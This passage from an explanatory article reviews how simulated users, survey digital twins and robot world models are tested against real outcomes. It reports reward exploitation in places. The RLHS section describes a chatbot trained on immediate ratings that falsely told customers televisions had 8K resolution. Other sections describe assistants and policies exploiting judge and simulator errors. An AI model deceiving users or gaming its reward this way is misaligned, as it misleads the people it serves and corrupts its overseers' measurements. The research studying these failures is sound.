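The table shows each assistant's average reward, rescaled to 100, when talking to the basic role-playing user and to the user trained on real messages. It also shows how often each assistant beat the untrained one in a study with people and on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users that the researchers had kept out of training.

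| Simulated user in training | Reward with basic role-player | Reward with user trained on real messages | WildBench wins (%) | Wins with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Role-player, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9 | not tested |
| Role-player with personality | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3 | not tested |
| Trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4 | 58.1 |

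In the study with people, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants side by side. For at least five turns, they picked the better response, and the conversation continued from the one they chose.

Training with the basic role-player raised the simulated reward by 20 points, but people chose the trained assistant over the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the simulated user fitted to real messages had a 58% win rate against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-player.

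Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the role-playing model's narrow range of behaviour. Its messages are clear, cooperative and predictable, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant can earn a high reward from the role-playing model without learning to handle these behaviours, so the result is a mild case of model exploitation.

Testing assistants with simulated users they had not trained with revealed part of the problem. When talking to the user fitted to real messages, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored almost 10 points below the best assistant. The best assistant did no worse than the other when both talked to the role-player. It also scored 6 points higher with a new simulated user fitted to later conversations with different chatbots.

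The paper suggests testing assistants with simulated users as a cheap substitute for a study with people. The tests ranked the assistants correctly, but they also scored the assistant trained with the basic role-player 12 points above the untrained one, and people noticed no such gain. One possible reason is that the same two judges gave the reward in both training and the tests, so the assistant may have learned what those judges score highly.

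Using a larger model did little to improve role-playing simulators. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the personality version with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the WildBench win rate over the untrained assistant went from 61.3% to 60.0% and 63.3%, respectively. With simulators fitted to real messages, the rate rose from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user, while a larger fitted model reproduces the real messages more closely.

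The experiment leaves some doubt about how much better the fitted simulator is. People never tried the assistants trained with the better role-players. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's lead over the personality version was smaller, with a 58.5% win rate, and WildBench comes from the same source as the fitted simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant per simulator, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

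The benefit was largest in creative writing and editing, and there was no clear benefit in mathematics or coding. Participants judged each reply immediately, so the study could measure their initial preference but not whether a personal statement later helped anyone get admitted or hired.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Companies also use simulated people to test a finished system. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, has a language model play an airline or retail customer while an AI agent tries to resolve the request. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people across 165 tasks, with three people per task. They compared these conversations with those the same agent had with 31 simulators.

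The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give their names, order numbers and dates all at once, while a real customer might begin with just "Hi, I need help with a return". The table compares people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many researchers have used to simulate users.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
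| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers were more likely to complain that a fee was ridiculous, while simulated ones politely tried something else. These counts are approximate because they depend on matching words and phrases, but the agent also completed more tasks with simulated customers. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and its success rate was higher than with people when most of the general-purpose models played the customer. A company that relied on the simulated result would overestimate how many requests its agent could handle.

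Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 47 and 67. One of them, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0, although it learned from WildChat messages in much the same way as Berkeley's best simulator.

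The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. WildChat users make open-ended requests, whereas a τ-bench customer must follow a detailed brief that specifies flights, orders and limits. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. Berkeley's simulator was also larger, and Suh and colleagues used it for the same kind of conversation it was trained on. As with any simulator fitted to records, training on real messages seems to help most when those messages resemble the intended use.

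Describing real customers in the instructions did not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues added their findings about people to GPT-5-mini's instructions and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated judgements also had errors. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, on scales with three to five options. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than theirs for how human the agent seemed and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower for whether it had completed the task. Because the bias varied between questions, subtracting the same amount from every rating would not correct it.

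The results of the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one, also differed from the participants' judgments. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Because the participants were playing a role and had no real flights to cancel, actual customers might be even less patient.

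### Digital twins of survey respondents

A simulated customer only has to behave plausibly, but a digital twin of a survey respondent has to give the answers of one particular person. Published results on how well digital twins do this seem to conflict.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

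People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers used *normalised accuracy*, which divides how often the model matches a person's answers by how often that person matches their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the figures from an earlier version of the study. Normalised accuracy was 0.83 when the model received the interview, 0.86 when it received the interview and other survey answers, and 0.74 when it received only demographic facts such as age, sex and race.

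Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, politics and hiring by algorithm. Across 164 outcomes and 1,784 participants, the average correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was only 0.20. The table compares the full twins with simpler alternatives.

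| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. On this measure, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than twins given only demographic facts.

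### Why high accuracy and low correlation can both hold

Normalised accuracy measures how often a model predicts a person's answer correctly, relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A model that predicts yes for everyone matches 80% of them, so its normalised accuracy is $0.80/0.90 = 0.89$. But its correlation with their answers is effectively zero, because a correlation across people measures how well the model predicts who would answer higher and who lower, and this model predicts the same answer for everyone.

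Twins can also rank people better without getting closer to their actual answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 and 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

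A score of 0.86 is hard to interpret without the 0.74 from demographics alone. The interviews and survey answers raised the score by 0.12, a little under half of the 0.26 gap between the demographic version and people's own consistency. The current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reports raw accuracies. Demographics gave 60.4%, barely more than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. The interview and survey together gave 72.8%, and people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the interview and survey closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency.

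Correlations can mislead as well, depending on what they compare. Most people rate some statements far higher than others, so a model that rates popular statements highly will correlate strongly with almost any one person's answers. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier interview study calculated its correlations across each person's answers, whereas they calculated theirs across people, one question at a time. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both for twins built from the same 500-question survey. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, while those across one person's answers were medium to large.

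Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how much of a twin's accuracy comes from knowing the typical answer. They predicted each person's answer to a question using the average of everyone else's answers to it. This was more accurate than the language model's predictions in all four datasets they examined. The average is a useful baseline, but it can't replace the model for a new question because it isn't available until people have answered.

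Ahn and colleagues found that people's inconsistency explains only part of the low correlation. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found a correlation of 0.61 when the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and about 0.23 between people and their twins. Most of what the twins missed was therefore a stable part of how those people answer.

The studies also asked different kinds of questions, which probably explains some of the remaining difference. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about 10% of the scored survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. The mega-study asked about new situations that the twins' profiles rarely covered. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a German household survey, tested them on other questions from the same survey, and reached a correlation of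 0.59 across people. A rich profile seems to help when it contains information relevant to the question.

Further training can improve one of these properties at the expense of another. In the mega-study, training a model on people's earlier answers widened the typical spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model captured less than half as much of what was distinctive about each person's answers to particular questions.

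### Averages and the effects of a change

A company that wants only the average answer doesn't need an accurate simulation of each person. The twins in the mega-study missed the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error from asking ten randomly chosen people. Asking more people would shrink the sampling error, but adding more twins would not remove a bias they share. A sample of real answers can help correct that bias.

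To choose between two policies, the company has to know how people's answers change with the policy. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and their twins. Twins built from interviews and surveys typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9, and those built from demographics by a factor of 8.2. The effects that were larger in people were also larger in the twins, but five experiments are too few to establish that this pattern is reliable. In one experiment with no detectable effect on people, the demographic twins showed a statistically significant effect.

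Twins also tend to be more rational than the people they represent. Zhang and Ma gave twins a scenario in which they had to decide whether to accept a vaccine that carries some risk. Around 45% of people usually refuse, but the refusal rate was between 0.2% and 9.4% for the five models with reported figures. A health service that planned a campaign with these twins would greatly underestimate refusal. Park and colleagues found a similar problem in economic games played for real money, where even the full twins, built from interviews and surveys, predicted each player's choice no better than the average choice did.

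### Feedback after simulated consequences

Simulated people can also help with the delay between advice and its consequences, which is a problem for Silver and Sutton's argument. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating those consequences before asking for a rating of the advice.

They set out to improve *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings. A rater who judges advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out. Let $U(s)$ be the value of following the advice if the true situation is $s$. The two kinds of rating then estimate

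$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the rater believes after talking to the chatbot, and $P$ is what a separate world model predicts. The chatbot can raise the first value by making the rater too optimistic. It cannot raise the second that way, because the world model does not see the conversation.

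The main experiment used a simulated shop in which a customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome of the purchase, and judged which conversation in a pair was better. Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on judgements made at the end of the conversation and another on judgements made after the simulated outcome.

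A separate score measured the customer's true benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$1,000 when \$800 would have been enough scores 0.8. As training with immediate judgements continued, simulated satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

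The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
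| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular until people learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, and that simulated consequences can correct this for real users. But the purchases were hypothetical, and the participants chose among prepared questions and answers. The consequence was also unusually easy to establish, because a table of product features showed whether a television had 8K resolution. A rater who could see that table would have caught the false claims without simulating the future.

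Liang and colleagues argue that the method still works if the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort the model's predictions. That holds for errors that the conversation causes, but a world model can also be wrong about the products. If it wrongly predicts that cheap televisions last ten years, hindsight judgements will favour recommending them, and the chatbot can do so without lying. For advice on choosing a degree or managing an illness, the simulator would have to forecast years ahead, with all the errors such forecasts can contain.

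## Testing a simulator against real outcomes

A robot's attempt to pick up a cup lasts seconds, so researchers can run the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot, then compare the results within days. These comparisons are a good guide to what a proper test involves, even for fields where real results take years.

Real trials are still slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that spent 100 hours of human labour on 2,500 attempts, or 2.4 minutes per attempt. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 65%, a team needs about 1,500 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the same rate, those attempts would take about 120 hours in total. A reliable simulator would save most of that time, but a team would first have to test its reliability.

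### Three measures of agreement

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and a simulator predicts 50%, 55% and 30%.

The most direct measure is the *gap in success rate*, the simulated rate minus the real one. Here the gaps are −30, −5 and −20 percentage points, and their average size is 18.3 points. This measure matters most to someone deciding whether a policy is good enough to use.

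The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the real and simulated rates follow a straight line. If policy $i$ has a real success rate $R_i$ and a simulated rate $P_i$, and bars mark averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(P_i-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2}}$$

In the example, $r = 0.025/\sqrt{0.0467 \times 0.035} \approx 0.62$. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

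The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[(P_i<P_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

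The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the simulator ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the example, the simulator ranks the first policy below the second, although the first is better by 0.2, so each of these policies contributes 0.2. The third is correctly ranked last and contributes 0, so the MMRV is $(0.2+0.2+0)/3 \approx 0.13$.

A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the real rates are 80%, 60% and 50%, a simulator that predicts 50%, 30% and 20% is 30 points too low on every rate, but its correlation is 1 and its MMRV is 0. A simulator that predicts 62%, 63% and 64% is off by only 11.7 points on average, but it reverses the order.

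The choice of policies also affects the scores. The MMRV cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst real success rates, so it is small when the policies are about equally good. A correlation tends to be higher when the test includes some very bad policies, because even a crude simulator can rank those below good ones.

### Eight robot policies in the Veo video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real robot attempts. The researchers further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The adapted model takes the robot's current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates what the robot's four cameras would see next.

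The researchers tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes, and others were in a different language. Each simulated attempt started from real camera images and ran for eight seconds, during which the policy responded to the generated video. People then watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

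The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones, but they were too low. A team could use this simulator to choose the best version of a policy, but would need real trials to find out how often that version succeeds. One likely reason for the low predictions is that the model still handles contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one generated video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else.

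### Changed scenes and unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict performance in unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to change the starting picture, adding a coloured cloth in the background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policies on the robot.

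For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the model predicted that the toys would matter least, the background more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real results agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06 across the four kinds of change. Four points are weak evidence on their own, since a correlation that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The study also compared five policies within each kind of change. The predictions followed the real results closely for backgrounds and toys, but the policies were hard to rank on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly.

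The videos also helped explain some of the failures. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, an object it had been trained on. A success rate alone would not have shown that the policy was ignoring the instruction.

The researchers then used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour that would be risky to provoke on a real robot. They generated scenes in which safety depended on how the robot carried out an instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors when told to close it. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers set up these scenes with real props.

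Finding a policy's dangers is a good use for an imperfect simulator, because a real trial can confirm each suspected danger and a false alarm does little harm. Finding dangers this way doesn't establish that a policy is safe. The study gives examples of dangers the simulator found, but doesn't estimate how many it missed.

### Successes that never happened

Other simulators make policies look better than they are. Researchers usually train robot video models on human demonstrations, in which the robot nearly always succeeds. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlayWorld* that such a model learns little about failed contact, so a small prediction error during a grasp can turn a failure into a simulated success.

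To collect more varied data, the researchers let a robot play. One model used an image of the scene to generate something to try, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a policy attempted it. The robot could run unsupervised for up to eight hours, and it often failed in informative ways. The researchers trained one simulator on six hours of demonstrations and another on six hours of play. On missed grasps, a standard measure of visual error was 0.080 for the simulator trained on demonstrations and 0.066 for the one trained on play. On successful attempts, the errors were almost equal, at 0.084 and 0.082. This fits their explanation, since the play data helped most with the events that demonstrations leave out.

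In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the same bias without new robot data. They altered recorded movements so that the robot might miss an object, and had several world models generate the results. The exact outcomes of the altered movements were unknown, but people could still spot and label some mistakes, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it. The researchers trained a judge on these labels and used its scores to train their world model further. In 160 test cases with altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

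They then tested whether the improved model could predict how often policies succeed. Four policies supplied 240 movement sequences for three tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. That makes 24 combinations with ten attempts each. The average gap in success rate was 12.9 points for a baseline model and 7.1 for the improved one. The line that best fits the baseline's predictions is

$$\text{predicted rate} = 0.087 + 0.919 \times \text{actual rate}$$

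A policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would therefore get a prediction of about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would get 91%. The baseline mostly overestimated weak policies, by simulating successes after failed grasps.

The "actual" rates in this test came from RoboTwin, a physics simulator, so the test compared one simulator with another. Programmers know exactly what happened in a physics simulator, which makes scoring easy, but the simulator may model a slipping object incorrectly. The test also used movements that the policies had already produced, so it did not measure how a policy would react to errors in the generated video. In the Veo study, the policies did have to react to generated video.

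### When the best policy looks worse than its rivals

*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used a physics simulator, LIBERO, as the reference. The researchers ran eight robot policies from the same 300 starting positions in LIBERO, in their own world model, and in an existing video model they had adapted for comparison. The policies' success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%.

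The comparison model's correlation with LIBERO was 0.91, which sounds reassuring. But it underestimated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points:

| Success in LIBERO (%) | Comparison model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|
| 79.0 | 67.0 |
| 82.0 | 69.3 |
| 85.0 | 66.7 |

The best of the three policies gets the lowest prediction. The high correlation came largely from separating good policies from poor ones, but a developer usually has to choose between several good versions of a policy. Choosing the middle policy here would lose the developer only 3 points, but the developer might also abandon a training run because the simulator missed its improvements.

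The PrimeSim model did much better. It ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO, with a correlation of 0.99 and an average gap of 2.8 points. The small average gap is more convincing than the exact order at the top, which may be partly luck because a 3-point difference over 300 attempts could arise by chance. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they tested policies only in simulation and have yet to show that the model can stand in for a physical robot.

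### Matching individual attempts

A simulator can predict the right success rate even when its predictions for individual attempts are wrong. Suppose a robot succeeds in its first five attempts and fails in the next five, while the simulator predicts the reverse. Both success rates are 50%, but the simulator is wrong about every attempt.

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark that checks individual simulated outcomes against real robots. It contains 2,989 recordings across eight tasks. About half come from people operating the robot and half from policies, including failed attempts. The researchers also collected simulated attempts from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Three people independently scored each complete attempt from 0 to 3, on a scale that ranked a correct outcome above video quality. Correct outcomes scored 3 if the video was also accurate and 2 if it was flawed. Wrong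 outcomes scored 1 if the video was stable and 0 if it wasn't.

The paper's 324,000 simulated rollouts are short segments. A complete attempt contains about 20 to 30 of them, so they probably amount to between 11,000 and 16,000 complete attempts, which is still a large number. Ma and colleagues conclude that a simulator's value for testing policies depends mainly on whether it keeps following the robot's movements over a long rollout, and much less on how realistic individual frames look.

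A small real-robot test by Bardhan and colleagues also suggests that better video does not guarantee much better evaluation. Their training method made an existing model's video more accurate in nearly every paired comparison, but the correlation between simulated and real results, across three policies and three tasks, rose only from 0.796 to 0.822. The MMRV improved more, from 0.053 to 0.006. With so few policies and tasks, the change in correlation could easily be due to chance.

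### Why a good ranking does not justify training

Suppose a simulator counts a grasp as successful whenever the gripper closes within two centimetres of an object. Three existing policies either grasp the object squarely or miss it by much more than that. Their real success rates are 80%, 60% and 50%, and the simulator predicts all three exactly, so the correlation is 1 and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.

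A team now trains a fourth policy in this simulator. It learns to close the gripper one centimetre from the object every time, so it succeeds in 100% of simulated attempts and no real ones. Adding this policy to the test changes the correlation from 1 to −0.56 and the MMRV from 0 to 0.68. The original test was accurate for the policies it covered, but none of them made the movement that the simulator gets wrong.

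Testing more policies helps reveal a simulator's errors only if the policies behave differently enough from one another. The Veo and PrimeSim studies each tested eight policies that were all versions of one design. Versions of one design probably behave alike in many ways, so a simulator could rank them all correctly and still be wrong about movements that none of them makes.

The direct remedy is to test the newly trained policy too. Davies and colleagues did this after 200 steps of training inside PrimeSim. The policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. The gap stayed below 2 points, so there was no sign that the policy had gained its score by exploiting PrimeSim's errors. But the researchers deliberately kept the training short, and longer training could open a gap like the one in the WoVR experiments.

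Two of the projects tested newly trained policies on real robots. Yin and colleagues report that training in their play-based simulator improved real-world success by up to 65%. Bardhan and colleagues trained a policy on 50 simulated attempts at picking up blocks, then tested it in 20 real attempts. Its average progress on the task was 0.67, up from 0.35 before training. A policy trained on attempts from the original video model reached 0.56. The two simulators had almost the same correlation with real results, but the policies trained on their output may differ noticeably; 20 attempts are too few to be sure.

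Each of these tests covers only the policy as it was when tested. If training continues, the policy changes and needs new real trials.

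## Testing a simulator before the real outcomes exist

A company can't directly check a simulator's six-month forecast for a new ranking until it has six months of real results, and by then it no longer needs the forecast. Robotics researchers avoid this problem because they can run the same policy on a real robot the next day. A company or hospital with slow outcomes has to rely on indirect evidence. It can run the simulator on old cases whose results are known, compare the first few weeks of real results with the forecast, see whether other simulators give similar forecasts, and look for records that contradict the simulator's predictions.

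### Replaying completed cases

In a replay, the company tests the simulator on an old decision as if it were new. It picks a ranking change from two years ago, fits the simulator only to data from before that launch, and compares the simulator's six-month forecast with what happened. The Delphi-2M test on Danish health records was also a replay, but it checked forecasts of disease under ordinary care. Replaying an old launch is a better test for a company choosing between rankings, because it shows whether the simulator can predict the effect of a change.

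Each launch counts as roughly one test, however many people used the service. If the simulator gets the direction of the effect right for 18 of 20 past launches, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Those 20 launches also provide little evidence about kinds of change the company has never made. If none of them made users lose trust in the service, a good score on them doesn't show that the simulator would predict such a loss.

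Using information that nobody had at the time can easily spoil a replay. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses four sets of past records to learn policies for choosing students' exercises. Its evaluation relies on an estimate of each student's ability based on the student's complete record, including answers given after the decision under review. The paper acknowledges that no such estimate exists for a new student, and that one built up as the student works would be less accurate at first.

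That project estimates each policy's value directly from the records by off-policy evaluation, without a student simulator. The new policies scored better than the old ones on students held out of training. But according to the paper, when a new policy differs greatly from the old one, the estimation methods give conflicting results and fewer of the records are useful. For example, if a new policy matches each recorded choice half the time, it matches ten choices in a row for only one student in 1,024, or about ten in 10,000. The paper recommends that teaching systems deliberately vary some of their choices, so that later records cover more options.

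### Checking the first few weeks

Once the new ranking is live, the company can compare each week's results with the forecast. A clear difference shows that the simulator is wrong about this ranking. But the simulator can match the early results and still be wrong about later ones, as happened with the simulator that passed eight weekly checks before users began to lose trust.

Suppose the company believes there is an 80% chance that the simulator is right about all six months, a 10% chance that it goes wrong within eight weeks, and a 10% chance that it goes wrong only later. If the simulator passes a perfect eight-week check, the 80% rises only to 89% ($0.8/0.9$). Measuring more users in those weeks can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about later months.

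The company should also write down the forecast before the launch. If it has several simulators or many settings to choose from, someone who has seen the first weeks of results can usually find a version that fits them.

### Comparing several simulators

A policy that does well only in the simulator used to design it may be exploiting that simulator's errors. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed a check for this after an experiment with software that teaches fractions to children aged about ten. They had fitted a model of how students learn and used it to derive a policy for choosing each student's next activity. The policy led to higher test scores than a standard sequence of exercises in the fitted model, but did no better than that sequence in the classroom.

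The matrix has a row for each of several student models and a column for each teaching policy, and each cell holds the test score that the model predicts. The models make different assumptions about learning, and at least some of them played no part in designing the policies. Suppose the predicted scores out of 16 are:

| Student model | Standard lessons | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used to design A | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
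| Second model | 8.5 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Third model | 9.0 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

One model predicts a gain of 2.5 points for Policy A, the largest of any policy, but the other two predict that it would do worse than standard lessons. Policy B has a smaller predicted gain, but all three models predict one, so it is the better candidate for a classroom trial. A later comparison of this kind for the fractions experiment showed that the researchers could have known in advance that their policy might not help.

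The matrix worked less well when the same researchers used it to choose a policy in advance. They chose one that gave students the quickest problems first and skipped skills that a student seemed to have mastered. The models predicted gains of 0.31 to 2.23 points over the standard sequence, and most predicted at least one point. In an experiment with 220 students, students averaged 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the standard sequence.

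The researchers traced the failure partly to an assumption all the models shared. Each model used earlier records to estimate how long a student would need for a problem. In those records, students had often reached the "quick" problems after a lot of practice. When the new policy put these problems first, students took much longer on them. The new students also came from a different population than those in the earlier data. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence if they all learned from the same records, although disagreement is still a useful warning.

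Other teaching policies have done better in the classroom. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) tested a policy that had learned to imitate expert tutoring from past records, without a simulator or a stated reward. In a study of 104 students, it significantly outperformed a non-adaptive baseline on four of five measures of learning. Students under the new policy could also choose their own activities, unless the policy overrode them, and students under the baseline could not, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from what the policy had learned. Researchers could measure the gain soon after teaching ended, but they would have to wait much longer to measure effects on the students' later careers.

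### Why records cannot certify a twin

Looking for contradictions between the simulator and the records requires fewer assumptions than any of these checks. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) set out a general method in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*. They call a twin correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of treatments, it simulates the same range of futures, with the same frequencies, as would occur in real patients who received those treatments. A correct twin need not predict what happens to any one patient, since chance may affect the outcome.

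Ordinary records cannot show that a twin meets this definition, because they don't contain the outcomes that untreated patients would have had if treated. The two hospitals with identical records but opposite best treatments were an example. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) distinguishes this problem from statistical uncertainty, which data from more patients would reduce.

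Researchers can certify a digital twin if their data have no hidden confounding, which a randomised trial guarantees. This assumption can also be reasonable in some engineering problems, where the next state follows exactly from the recorded state and the command. Cornish and colleagues think it rarely holds for typical patient data, so they look for predictions that every correct twin must make and test whether the twin in question makes them. Failing any of these tests proves that the twin is wrong somewhere, but it may still be wrong if it passes them all.

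### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 60% of patients received a treatment and 30% of those died. Treated patients who died then make up 18% of all patients. The other 40% went untreated, and nobody knows how many of them would have died with the treatment. It could be none or all of them, so if everyone had received the treatment, the death rate would have been between 18% and 58%.

The records rule out a twin's prediction that 10% of patients would die if everyone were treated, whatever reasons the doctors had for their treatment choices. A prediction of 40% may be right, but the records are equally consistent with 20% or 55%.

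The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. For an outcome $Y$ that lies between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$, and a treatment $a$, the lower bound on the average outcome is

$$Q_{\text{lo}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y\cdot\mathbb{1}(A=a) + y_{\text{lo}}\cdot\mathbb{1}(A\neq a)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the treatment that a patient actually received. The formula uses the recorded outcome for patients who received $a$ and the lowest possible outcome for everyone else. The upper bound $Q_{\text{up}}$ uses $y_{\text{up}}$ instead. As a share of the full range from $y_{\text{lo}}$ to $y_{\text{up}}$, the gap between the bounds equals the share of patients who did not receive $a$, which is 40% in the example. A common treatment therefore gives narrow bounds and a demanding test, and a rare one gives wide bounds.

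These bounds alone cannot show whether a treatment helps. If 25% of the untreated patients died, then by the same reasoning, the death rate with nobody treated would be between 10% and 70%. Compared with treating nobody, treating everyone could then prevent up to 52 deaths per 100 patients or cause up to 48. So a twin can pass both tests and still rank the two options in the wrong order.

When treatment consists of several doses, few patients receive exactly the same sequence, so the bounds become very wide. If only 5% of all patients received a particular four-hour sequence, the bounds would cover 95% of the possible range. But perhaps half of the patients whose blood pressure stayed very low received it, because their condition called for it. Restricting the question to those patients would narrow the bounds to 50% of the range.

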